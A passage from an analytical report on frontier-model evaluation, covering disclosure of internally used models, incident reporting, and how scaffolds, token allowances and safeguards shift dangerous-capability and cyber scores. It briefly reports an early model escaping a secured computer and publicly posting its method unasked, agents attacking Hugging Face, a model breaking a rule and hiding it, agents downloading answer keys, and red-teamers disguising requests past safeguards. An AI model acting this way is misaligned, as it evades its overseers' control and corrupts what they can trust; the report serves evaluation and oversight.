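The possible harm is harder to trace. Neither Epoch AI nor Garrity reports an attack that Anthropic's publications helped cause. The first articles about the GAO report appeared within days of its release, so it means almost nothing that they mention no copycats. Kevin Walsh, the agency's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the agency had foreseen the danger and held a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish at all. He concluded that silence would be like "putting your head in the sand". The prompts are secret, but the report still creates an attention hazard, because malicious people can learn from it that ordinary chatbots are worth trying.

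Several quiet months after an announcement are weak evidence too. Suppose a publication causes serious attacks at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is

**P(none) = e^(−λt)**

If the publication causes one serious attack every five years on average, λ is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none in the first seven months is e^(−0.2 × 7/12), or about 89%. One extra attack every five years could outweigh every benefit of publishing if the attack were bad enough. Seven months without an attack do rule out a rate as high as one a month, for which the chance of seeing none is under 0.1%. Both figures are correct only if investigators would recognise an attack's connection to the publication, which is optimistic, since an attacker who got an idea from a model report has no reason to mention it.

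Some sceptics used the same kind of evidence about release rather than publication, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its launch doesn't show what would happen if a model with the same abilities had none.

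### Models that only the developer uses

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the public first learned of the model about two weeks before the April announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post. Anthropic published the model report six weeks after internal use began.

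Some secrecy in those weeks was useful, because partners could start looking for flaws before attackers knew that such a model existed. When a company announces a powerful model, thieves and foreign intelligence services also learn whose weights are most worth stealing, and competitors learn how far behind they are. A developer may train dozens of versions that never matter, and a public report on each would make the important reports hard to find.

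A model can affect outsiders before it has any customers. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and notify a researcher. The model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, which could shorten the time everyone else has to prepare.

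Outsiders can check very little of what a developer says about whether its model could automate AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for this risk, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff had used the model every day and didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers. Their experience may be better evidence than a benchmark the model has already mastered, but only people inside the company have access to it. Embedded evaluators could interview those staff and look for examples that contradict their judgment.

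The best time for a developer to first notify the public about a model is when its staff begin using the model widely, rather than when customers can buy it. The developer could disclose that the model exists, what kinds of work it does, and whether it has crossed or might have crossed a capability threshold. It could give detailed scores, security arrangements and transcripts to a government body or embedded evaluators. OpenAI published some of this information about Astra in an August statement, before the model was on sale. A developer could delay the public notice to protect software that has not yet been fixed, but it should set a deadline in advance and tell a government in the meantime.

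Existing arrangements leave gaps in what the public learns about models used internally. California receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use but doesn't have to publish them. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover all its models at the time. According to the Mythos Preview model report, Anthropic must also publish an update between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. An unreleased model that staff start using the day after a risk report could therefore go undescribed in public for months.

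Developers need a faster way to report incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning cases where a model acts against what its developer or user intended. Such reports can inform outsiders about the riskiest models only if they cover models in training and internal use, and if the company can't delay them until a product launch. Each report should identify the model version, describe what happened and what harm resulted, and estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic, for example, estimated in its model report that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Readers also need to know how the developer looked for such behaviour, because a rate like this counts only the cases that its monitoring caught. The developer can withhold the method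 of any attack until it and anyone affected have fixed the weakness.

Without regular notices, the public has to rely on leaks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. In November, Axios again cited unnamed sources in a report on unreleased models. Such reports can alert legislators to what a company would rather not discuss. But readers can't tell what the source saw, which version of a model they meant, or whether they had a reason to exaggerate, and a company that has published nothing will have difficulty correcting errors in the reports.

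## How scaffolds and tools change capability scores

Larch's score on the 40 practice machines rose from 14 to 24 when its testers changed the model variant, the prompts, the scaffold and the token allowance together, so we can't tell from those two scores how much the scaffold contributed. Several studies have tried to isolate the scaffold's effect by changing it and keeping the model fixed, and their results seem to conflict. Some found differences of 28 points or more, while others found that a new scaffold changed about as many results as running the test again.

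### One task, step by step

Suppose Larch is attempting one of the 40 machines. The scaffold first sends it a prompt that states the goal, lists the tools and gives instructions. The prompt's wording alone can lower the score. For example, AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes located the right answer but didn't give it because it wasn't sure it had enough information.

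Larch runs commands through the scaffold by replying with tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format. Scaffolds limit the length of each reply, and a model that reasons at length may hit the limit before it writes the command. The coding tool Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but its rival OpenCode doesn't. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on 447 programming tasks. Thirty-four runs ended with a truncated reply, and 33 of those failed.

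The scaffold runs the command and returns the output. If it shortens a long output, it may remove the line that would have shown Larch the flaw. An extra tool can also raise a score without any extra skill. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

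After many commands, the record of the task may no longer fit in Larch's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The scaffold can delete the oldest entries, replace them with a summary or end the run. If it deletes essential information from the third command, Larch may spend the rest of the run trying to find it again.

When an approach fails, either the scaffold or the model has to decide whether to start again. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) studied this decision using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A general-purpose agent did worse than one built for the benchmark, even though its instructions explained when to restart a lost game. Rodionov moved that decision into the scaffold's code, and this change alone recovered about 34–60% of the gap.

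When Larch reports that it has finished or is stuck, the scaffold either accepts this or tells it to carry on. Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty. The scaffold then reminded it of the goal and resumed the same conversation, without advice about the game. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The runs also cost more, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

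The software around the scaffold can also mark a correct answer wrong. METR checked runs that had gone unexpectedly badly and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Faults can raise scores too. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that leaked data had invalidated one scaffold's results after they had already paid for the runs. They found this and the AssistantBench problem by reading logs, because a table of scores doesn't show why a run failed or succeeded.

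### Studies that found large differences

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The planner-actor-rater scaffold splits the work into three roles, and the planner-then-executor scaffold makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Five models, with extended reasoning switched off, attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold.

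The gap was largest on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. The study's primary analysis counts those runs as failures, which lowers the second score to 70% and the gap from 28 points to 14. It isn't clear which figure is better. The fault was unrelated to Opus's ability, but it occurred when models fetched web pages, so excluding those runs may also exclude some of the harder questions.

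ReAct also differed in its tools, with a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Excluding the spoiled runs, Opus's scores on those two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other, so much of the 28-point gap could come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

Organisation clearly mattered for some other models. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% with planner-actor-rater and 23% with planner-then-executor, using the same tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with planner-then-executor, by 86% to 75%. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, depended on it most, so evaluators can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

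The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000, and recorded accuracy and cost. They usually used a scaffold designed for the benchmark, and on some benchmarks they also used a general one. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech analyses leaderboard data on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

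Changing the scaffold also reordered the models. Gundlach and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The chance that two randomly chosen models keep the same order is (1 + τ)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so this chance was about 58%, not much better than the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

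### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking difference came from how scaffolds handled memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on puzzle games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

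OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the official scaffold, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a private set of games in September. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

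| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

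The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the scaffolds is still 36 points when both use the max setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at max in the Standard scaffold. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so a bigger budget can't explain its advantage.

Many readers saw the 99.9% score next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from a different scaffold, called Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the different scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

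ARC Prize now reports both scores, because the Standard scaffold compares companies' models on equal terms and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. The adapter score is closer to what a dangerous-capability test measures. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and summarising to its ordinary programming customers, so an attacker wouldn't need to build either.

### Studies that found small differences

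METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It usually runs models in one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions and others rate them. Critics suspected that models performed worse in these simple scaffolds than they would in commercial coding tools. In February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

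Neither product did significantly better. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. One possible reason the products didn't do better is that companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR tested only two models this way and thought better prompts might help both products moderately, so the comparison doesn't show that the scaffolds are equal.

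A model doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time, so two scaffolds can get different scores by chance. Most comparisons of scaffolds don't account for this, but Liu and Han did by repeating many of their runs unchanged. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

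On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run with the same model and scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted the remaining 447 usable tasks. Averaged over those four models, scores with the Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scaffolds differed by only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

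Costs varied more. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the lightest scaffold isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took more steps than Claude Code (141 versus 104) and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

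Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, similarly tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's scores differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Exgentic, an IBM study, compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. According to Rodionov, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the agent design did, although design still mattered for a given model.

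### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared different scaffolds. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model run commands, see the results and remember what it has done. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold left the model to preserve its own memory in notes. Adding an essential feature to a scaffold can raise a score substantially, while improving one that already works may add little. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks stayed within one task of its usual result.

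Even a sensible-looking scaffold can lower a model's score. Haiku's score halved when Starace moved it from one structured scaffold to the other. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably in part because of how OpenCode handles long replies. When Liu and Han raised the reply limit and reran the 73 affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits that explanation but could be chance.

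The studies also treated cost differently. METR initially gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds. Starace, ARC Prize, and Liu and Han let the cost vary and reported it. Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given price. A scaffold that doubles the cost for two extra points looks slightly better when only scores are compared, but much worse at equal cost. For a dangerous-capability test, the relevant limit is what the assumed attacker could afford. A hundredfold drop in cost could make an attack affordable for someone with a small budget, even if the top score didn't change.

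Most specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, so researchers can't tell whether a scaffold that does well is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues tried to deal with this by first predicting scores from price and benchmark alone, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

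That comparison probably overstates how much scaffolds matter relative to models. The calculation gives each model one adjustment that has to fit every benchmark, while most scaffolds have to fit only one benchmark. Holding price constant also removes some of the difference between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. Gundlach and colleagues caution that they measured most gains against one general scaffold, and that the specialist scaffolds might not work as well elsewhere. The evidence that switching scaffolds can save a lot of money is stronger than the evidence that scaffolds matter more than models.

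### How an average can hide a reversal

A scaffold can have almost no effect on average and still change which model looks most dangerous. Suppose testers run four hypothetical models, including Larch, on a large set of tasks with two scaffolds, and repeat the runs enough times that chance has little effect on the scores.

| Model | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 64% | 56% | 60% |
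| Alder | 56% | 66% | 61% |
| Rowan | 40% | 41% | 40.5% |
| Hazel | 20% | 21% | 20.5% |
| Average | 45% | 46% | 45.5% |

The usual way to divide up the variation starts by adding the squared distances of the eight scores from their average of 45.5, which gives 2,284. Differences between the models' averages account for 2,201 of this, or 96.4%. The difference between the scaffolds' averages accounts for 2, or 0.1%. The remaining 81, or 3.5%, is the interaction, which is how much particular models do better or worse with particular scaffolds.

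Larch scores 8 points higher than Alder with scaffold A but 10 points lower with scaffold B, even though the model explained 96% of the variation in scores and the scaffold 0.1%. If the threshold for stronger protections were 60%, Larch would fall below it when tested only with scaffold B, and Alder would fall below it when tested only with scaffold A.

The shares also depend on which models the testers include. If they leave out Rowan and Hazel, the same scores for Larch and Alder produce shares of 1% for the model, 1% for the scaffold and 98% for the interaction. A study that includes very weak and very strong models will therefore tend to find that the model explains nearly all the variation in scores. The shares also vary with the statistical method. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that no single division between model and agent design is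 correct, because the division depends on which factors the analyst assumes can interact. That study fitted eight statistical models and chose among them by how well they predicted results.

Real comparisons contain hints of such reversals. On Starace's harder questions, GPT-5.5 scored 76% to Gemini's 69% with ReAct, but 82% to Gemini's 86% with planner-then-executor. There were only 86 questions, so the second difference could easily be chance. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, which did so badly with Qwen3.8-27B, beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with that model on the larger set.

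Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much these interactions limit the reliability of rankings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used 29,923 runs and scored reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher value means the ranking is more likely to hold up under a new but similar test. Rankings of complete systems, with each model tied to its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

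More tasks can't fully close that gap. However many tasks testers add to one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

**R = M / (M + I/n)**

where M is the variance between models after averaging over scaffolds, I is the variance from the interaction, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, one scaffold gives a ceiling of 0.5 and three give 0.75. On the leaderboard, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, they would have raised it from 0.148 to 0.153.

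These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree. Agreement was 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. It was highest, at 0.85, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that on CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best with its specialist scaffold tended not to do best with Claude Code. Two scaffolds can both rank weak models below strong ones but order the strong ones differently. This probably explains the two findings, because Hardy and colleagues ranked 34 models of very different strength, while the comparison with Claude Code covered only Claude models.

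Capability thresholds make this problem worse because they depend on a model's actual score rather than its rank. Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. None of these comparisons tested dangerous abilities directly, and the leaderboard's nine benchmarks don't include cybersecurity. But GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more flaws with the better scaffold, so large effects can occur in cybersecurity too. A small average effect in coding studies is therefore a poor reason to test Larch with only one scaffold, since Larch may be an exception. Starace points out that even one alternative scaffold can reveal whether a score is fragile.

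## How the token allowance changes the measured capability

Larch's larger token allowance could explain part of its rise from 14 solved tasks to 24, because a run that uses up its tokens counts as a failure even if Larch was one command away from the hidden file.

An agent rereads the record of its work before each new command, so reading uses almost all of its token allowance. In the 60 agent tasks that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) examined, input made up 99.1% of the tokens, and most of it was text the provider had already stored from earlier steps. Providers charge much less for stored text, so long runs can be cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token allowance at about $10.

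### A score is one point on a curve

A capability curve shows how a model's success rate changes as it spends more tokens. For N runs on pass-or-fail tasks, the height of the curve at t tokens is

**S(t) = (runs that have succeeded by t tokens) / N**

Suppose Larch makes five attempts at one machine, each with an allowance of ten million tokens. Three attempts succeed, after 0.6 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two run out of tokens. Larch's success rate is therefore 20% at one million tokens, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. The two unfinished attempts might have succeeded at 12 million tokens or never, so 60% is a lower bound on Larch's success rate with a larger allowance. If the success rate had stayed flat from one million tokens to ten million, the testers would have better reason to think that more tokens wouldn't help.

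Averaged over many tasks, the success rate often rises smoothly with the token allowance. On its cyber tasks, for example, AISI found that each doubling of the allowance added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains the smooth rise by looking at tasks one at a time. Successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so as the allowance grows, the chance of success stays near zero, climbs over a fairly narrow range and then levels off. That range differs between tasks, so the average rises steadily.

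The cut-off can determine which model looks better. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave fifteen agents an hour for each scientific task. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes.

Both studies took the scores for small allowances from longer runs, which may make those scores too low. METR (2026) points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one expecting to work for a day. If Larch were told it had only one million tokens, it might skip some checks and finish in time. METR recommends telling agents their allowance, but doesn't know how much difference this makes.

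### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with ten million tokens can use them for one long attempt (serial use) or ten attempts of one million each (parallel use). Suppose Larch has a 60% chance of solving a certain task with ten million tokens but never solves it with fewer than four million, so ten short attempts would all fail. On another task, suppose it has a 20% chance with one million tokens and a 30% chance with ten million. The chance that at least one of ten independent short attempts succeeds on that task is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

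*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short attempts at equal total allowances. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) found that independent attempts beat an agent at equal cost on 216 competitive programming problems. These problems are short and self-contained, so the result may not apply to an attack with many dependent steps.

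An attacker can use one long attempt if they can pay for it and the provider doesn't interrupt it. Several short attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. Someone looking for a flaw in software can often test each result on their own copy, so a score that counts the best of ten attempts is realistic. On a live network, every failed attempt may set off an alarm. A novice who gets ten different answers to a biology question may be unable to pick the right one without laboratory work, so a best-of-ten score would overstate the help they received.

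Feedback from the evaluator also changes the measured capability. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submitted answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An attacker can get similar feedback on an exploit by running it, but not on answers to open-ended expert questions.

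### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI published its main findings in *More compute, more capability* in July 2026. Much of the technical detail is in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, and added AISI's existing data from two cyber benchmarks. On the public benchmarks, each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, always in the same simple scaffold. The scaffold summarised old material so that the agent could keep working after its context window filled up.

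| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual allowance (tokens) | AISI's allowance | Average gain beyond the usual allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
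| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI's cyber challenges | 71 | 2.5 million in AISI's earlier tests | 50 million | Not given |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | Not given | 100 million | Not given |

Where the usual allowance is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. AISI's post makes the software gain sound larger by reporting an increase of about 25% from one million to ten million tokens. Both figures can be right, because many published software engineering tests already allow several million tokens. The post also says that TerminalBench scores kept rising at ten times the usual allowance, but this is true only when counting from the bottom of the usual range.

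The cyber results are more worrying. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's 71 cyber challenges, or about six, only when the allowance exceeded ten million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens by the paper's measure, so even those scores are lower bounds. But the measure is lenient, because it counts any rise of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement.

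For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. It found that tokens follow a power law in human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI's examples don't fit that range well. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which implies an exponent above 1. *Think Fast* (2026) also found a steeper relationship, in which a tenfold rise in models' time horizons corresponded to about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. AISI's comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its allowance. If many of those are long tasks that need more tokens, the true exponent is higher than AISI's estimate.

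### Why newer models lose most

Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a fixed allowance cuts them off first. This has little effect on the score of a model that would have failed them anyway. Suppose testers give Larch and an older model, Rowan, ten tasks at each of three lengths, and each success takes the number of tokens shown.

| Time for a skilled person | Tokens needed | Rowan, 2 million allowed | Rowan, 20 million allowed | Larch, 2 million allowed | Larch, 20 million allowed |
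|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100,000 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 hours | 10 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total solved | | 14 of 30 (47%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Rowan solves one fewer task with the smaller allowance than with the larger one, and Larch solves seven fewer. This makes progress look slower, because Larch's lead over Rowan shrinks from eleven tasks to five.

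A newer model could escape this bias if it solved the long tasks with far fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks they analysed, but this improvement was less consistent than the gains in the range of tasks models could solve and in their reliability. These are average improvements, and according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

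The token allowance can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. On AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate for the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI sets the horizon at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. Across models released in the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger allowance. AISI had earlier estimated from tests at 2.5 million tokens that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Growth 60% faster than that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, though the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the past year.

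The direction of this change is more certain than its size. METR quotes an earlier AISI statement that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. A test with few failures gives little evidence about where success falls to 80%, so the 14-hour estimate is probably much less precise than the 2-hour one. AISI estimated the horizon for smaller allowances by counting successes that came after the allowance ran out as failures. If models would have worked faster under a limit they knew about, this method exaggerates how much the horizon rises with the allowance.

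A run at 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, which is far less than 14 hours of an expert's time and an amount many attackers could afford. Critics might still say that the score measures spending rather than ability, but a 14-hour job also costs more than a 2-hour job when a person does it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use more computing. They are attempting larger tasks, and they may also be using more computing on tasks of a given size.

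### Where more tokens add little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. That may also apply to written questions about biology, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that their scaffold or automatic marker could have hidden some improvement on HealthBench.

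On software tasks, however, METR saw almost no change in performance when it raised Claude Opus 4.5's allowance in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The result is preliminary and covers one model, but it is consistent with the small gains AISI found on software benchmarks beyond the usual allowances. It gives little reassurance about cyberattacks, where AISI found successes at well above ten million tokens.

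The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how many tokens an AI needs for it. AISI found wide variation around its trend and has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. The paper studied difficulty rather than tokens, but an evaluator who sets allowances from human time alone could easily give some tasks too few tokens and others too many.

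### Finding a large enough allowance

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest allowances that show what a model can do on a given set of tasks. Its proposed check is whether the model stops solving harder tasks as the allowance grows. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth at an allowance T as

**g = (S(T) − S(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2**

where g is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If Larch's score rises from 57% at five million tokens to 60% at ten million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth.

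A low g can be misleading when the task set has gaps. In the Larch and Rowan example, Larch solves nothing new between one million and ten million tokens. A tester who doubled the allowance from two to four million would measure g = 0 and miss seven successes. A scaffold that deletes essential notes can also flatten the curve. Evaluators therefore need tasks of many lengths, and some much longer runs to check that scores have levelled off. They also need to repeat the check for each new model, since a newer one may keep improving where its predecessor stopped.

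Some task sets may have no minimum sufficient token allowance. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for the smallest allowance at which a model reaches at least 95% of its accuracy with no token limit, and stays at or above that level at every larger allowance. On two sets of routine mathematics problems, 256 reasoning tokens were enough. On harder competition problems, accuracy never stabilised, so no allowance qualified.

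Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposes using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the allowance is too small for most attempts to succeed, and rises again when agents spend most of their extra tokens on hopeless attempts. The allowance with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is too small to find the most a model can do. A determined attacker may also pay for the less efficient attempts.

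Evaluators would save a lot of money if they could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs stopped at one million tokens, whereas the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those are the tasks evaluators need to find in a safety test.

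In its July post, AISI promised a further technical paper on breaking down these curves, and the work by Jorgensen and colleagues has since appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract doesn't mention the time-horizon estimates or the link between human time and tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues don't report them either. AISI described the work behind the power law as forthcoming. In the post, it gave only one sentence on how it fitted the horizons, which is too little for outsiders to check the 14-hour and 60% figures.

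## Testing safeguards and human users as parts of the system

Larch solved 24 of its 40 tasks with almost no safeguards and 2 of 40 as a product. The product also had a different scaffold and a much smaller token allowance, so the safeguards don't explain the whole drop. To find out what the safeguards contribute, the testers have to change only the safeguards. Suppose they test the coding assistant in three ways, always with 200,000 tokens a run.

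| Safeguards | Requests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Plain | 10 of 40 |
| On | Plain | 0 of 40 |
| On | Disguised by red-teamers | 2 of 40 |

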